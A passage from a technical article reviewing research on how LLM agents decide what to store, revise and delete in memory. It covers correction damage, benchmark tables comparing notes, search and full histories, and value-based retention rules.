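Suppose the agent has both facts in memory and then receives notice that Rue's receipt is no longer valid. If the agent keeps its old plan, the expected loss is 1/4. Changing only the receipt entry reduces the loss to zero. Resetting both entries also corrects the decisions about Rue and Verbena, but half the time it makes the agent redo finished work on Quince, for an expected loss of 1/8. The two corrections would score the same on a test that covered only Rue and Verbena.

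Lin and colleagues therefore judge a correction by three numbers: the loss on the task it was meant to fix, the change in loss on other tasks, and the resources used to make it. In their example, from one person's software and research projects, a revision of the memory improved support for a research plan but dropped a paragraph that another project's report needed. The memory still fitted within its 8-kilobyte limit when they put the paragraph back, so lack of space hadn't forced the deletion.

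A correction can also spread an error. Suppose a billing agent's memory wrongly lists a customer on the premium plan but correctly records the standard plan's price. A model that detects the mismatch may change the price to match the plan, which would make both entries wrong.

To measure this kind of damage, Lin and colleagues replayed 130 revisions that DeepSeek Flash had proposed for sets of linked projects. Accepting every revision made correct items wrong in 13 cases. Checking each item against the current entries it depended on reduced this to 5. They prevented all new damage by accepting an item only if everything it depended on, directly or indirectly, had also passed. But this strict rule also blocked good updates. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, proposed 114 revisions that did no new damage under any rule, and for these the strict rule raised the share of wrong items from 1.3 to 1.8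 percent.

These projects had exact rules that a program could check. Deciding whether a citation supports a sentence takes judgement, and a checker would make its own mistakes.

### Notes, search and full histories on 3,075 questions

Lin and colleagues also measured realized value on three sets of questions about past conversations: 1,986 from LoCoMo, 500 from LongMemEval-S and 589 from PersonaMem, which asks for the reply that best suits a user whose preferences change. DeepSeek Flash read each history before seeing any questions and wrote notes of at most 4,096 bytes, or perhaps 1,000 tokens. A keyword search could return about the same amount of original text. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-4.1-mini then each answered the questions with different combinations of the notes and the retrieved text. Scores are out of 100, and LoCoMo's score measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

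| Test and model | Nothing | Notes | Search | Notes and search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, DeepSeek | 16.7 | 39.7 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek | 8.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | 9.8 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| PersonaMem, DeepSeek | 45.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
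| PersonaMem, GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 59.3 |

Notes and search together always scored higher than either alone, but the gain varied widely. On LongMemEval-S, adding either one to the other gained about 20 points. On LoCoMo, search contributed most of the score, and adding notes to it gained only about 3 points. On PersonaMem, adding search to the notes gained 3.9 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.5 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gain could be chance.

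The full history was best for both models on LongMemEval-S, but on LoCoMo it did worse than notes and search. An ideal agent would never do worse with the full history, so this loss comes from the models or the scoring. Much of it is on 446 trick questions that the conversations don't answer. For these, LoCoMo's scorer accepts only certain phrases, such as "not mentioned", and rejects "I do not know". On the other 1,540 questions, the full history was ahead by nearly 2 points. A different prompt also changed DeepSeek's result with the full history from 1.1 points above search to 9.0 points below it.

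How often the agent used the notes determined whether they saved more tokens than it took to write them. The table shows DeepSeek's input tokens per question, including those used to write the notes, which are spread over the questions about each history. The PersonaMem total is calculated from the paper's separate counts for writing and reading.

| Test | Questions per history | Notes and search | Full history |
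|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 198.6 | 2,326 | 32,040 |
| PersonaMem | 2.65 | about 11,300 | 26,354 |
| LongMemEval-S | 1 | 115,743 | 113,708 |

To write the notes, a model has to read the whole history once, which takes about as many tokens as answering one question from it. By these counts, the notes save tokens from the second question onwards. The counts don't include discounts for text a model has recently processed, or the tokens needed to update the notes as a real history grows.

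Search alone is a harder baseline to beat because it has no writing step, so notes are worth their extra tokens only if they improve the answers. On LoCoMo, notes raised DeepSeek's score by 2.9 points over search alone and used roughly 1,200 more tokens per question. On LongMemEval-S, they raised it by 18.8 points but used more than 110,000 extra tokens per question.

MemTensor's interest in the outcome probably matters little here, because the tests used plain notes and ordinary keyword search rather than the company's products, and the full history performed better in several comparisons. The tests are still limited, because one model wrote all the notes, at one length, and every task was a question about the past.

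### An estimate for every write and deletion

To use these ideas, a harness would need to estimate a memory's value before the result is available. In *Beyond Heuristics*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a design for this. They work at China Telecom's AI institute, which has its own memory system. In their design, one component proposes additions and another proposes deletions. Each proposal comes with an estimate of its long-term value and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. A third component decides what to do and can block a deletion if the uncertainty is too high.

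The estimated value of an operation is the expected sum

*C*₀ + γ*C*₁ + γ²*C*₂ + …

Here *C*₀ is its contribution to the current step, *C*₁ to the next, and so on. The factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant benefits count for less. If γ is 0.99, a benefit 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the same benefit now. So the billing agent could keep its note about the time zone through many sessions that don't use it, provided the estimate includes the chance that the invoice test may fail again.

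The measure of uncertainty separates a memory that is probably useless from one with little evidence either way. A rule that deletes whatever an agent hasn't used lately, like one that Xiong and colleagues tested, treats them the same. This distinction matters more for deletions than for additions, because the harness can later remove a bad memory it added but may not be able to restore a good one it deleted.

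Sun and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to produce either number. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, tested a related rule that deletes a memory only when its estimated value is clearly negative, even after accounting for uncertainty. Of the memories deleted, 5.2% were needed for a question, compared with 9.0% when the rule ignored uncertainty.

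### Why the estimates are hard to get

In this theory, a memory's value depends on a set of future tasks, which the theory doesn't supply. Suppose an agent can keep only one of two facts, and between 20 and 80 percent of later questions will be about the first. Either fact could be better to keep, by up to 0.3 in expected loss. Lin and colleagues can calculate this range, but someone still has to decide whether to plan for the most likely case or guard against the worst.

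The strongest part of Hatchery's argument for delaying compression is that a model that waits for the question doesn't have to guess which facts to keep. Suppose a history contains eight independent yes-or-no facts, and the question could be about any one of them. A memory written in advance has to include all eight to be safe, while a model that sees the question first and can reread the history needs only the relevant one.

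A memory's past usefulness is a poor predictor of its usefulness for future questions. On LoCoMo, Behnam and Wang found that most of the memories they studied mattered for only one question in thirty. They could estimate fairly well which memories a particular question needed. But when they combined the estimates into one score per memory, no score correlated above 0.10 with the memory's usefulness on new questions, and none gave a better policy than keeping everything.

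The search also misses many memories that questions need. Removing such a memory changes nothing, so its estimated value is close to zero even if it contains the answer. In Behnam and Wang's experiments, the search never returned 54 percent of the needed memories on one part of LongMemEval and 67 percent on LoCoMo. They propose reserving a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories and checking whether the answers improve. This raised the chance from 54 to 66 percent that a randomly picked needed memory had a higher estimate than a randomly picked unneeded one. But they had made sure that the needed memories were among those sampled, and the practical methods they tried for choosing the sample found almost none of them.

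Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If two notes both record the time zone, removing either one does no harm, so each looks worthless, and a harness that deleted both for that reason would lose the fact. *MemCredit* (2026) therefore measures what a memory adds to many selections of other memories, and treats its value as specific to the situation.

A note can also prove useful long after the agent writes it, and the credit may belong to an older note. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, trained a model that rewrites a short memory as it reads through a document. They scored each rewrite by comparing how well the memory worked before and after it, on the current passage and all later ones, so a rewrite got no credit for information the memory already held. The trained model's memories were 79 percent shorter than before training, and the system that read them extracted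 information more accurately. But training requires the right answers for the later passages, which a working agent hasn't seen yet.

Choosing what to remember would be difficult even with perfect estimates. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description: A Rate-Distortion Framework for Agent Memory* (2026) proves that two histories can safely share one memory only if a single action is good enough for both. It also proves that finding the best way to divide histories among a limited number of memories is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

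A simple rule, such as keeping whatever the agent uses most, may therefore be the better choice. Lin and colleagues give an example where it isn't. A harness has room for the full text of only one of two notes. It keeps a link to the other, and following the link fails half the time. The agent needs one note in 90 percent of jobs, where a mistake means a loss of 1, and the other in 10 percent, where a mistake means a loss of 100. Keeping the full text of the commonly needed note gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, while keeping that of the rarely needed one gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45.

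The possible saving, Δ, is 4.55. Choosing by estimated value is certain to beat the simple rule if

Δ > 2ε + ζ + *c*

where ε is the largest error in the estimates, ζ is how far the harness may fall short of the best choice by its own estimates, and *c* is the extra cost of estimating and choosing. The error counts twice because a bad option may look better than it is while the best one looks worse. In this example, if the estimates could be off by 2 and ζ is zero, the extra work can cost up to 0.55. With estimates off by 3, the formula no longer guarantees any benefit.

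Lin and colleagues describe experiments that would test this rule and the rule for reading an archive, but they haven't run them. None of the agents in their studies used estimated values to decide what to keep or when to look something up.
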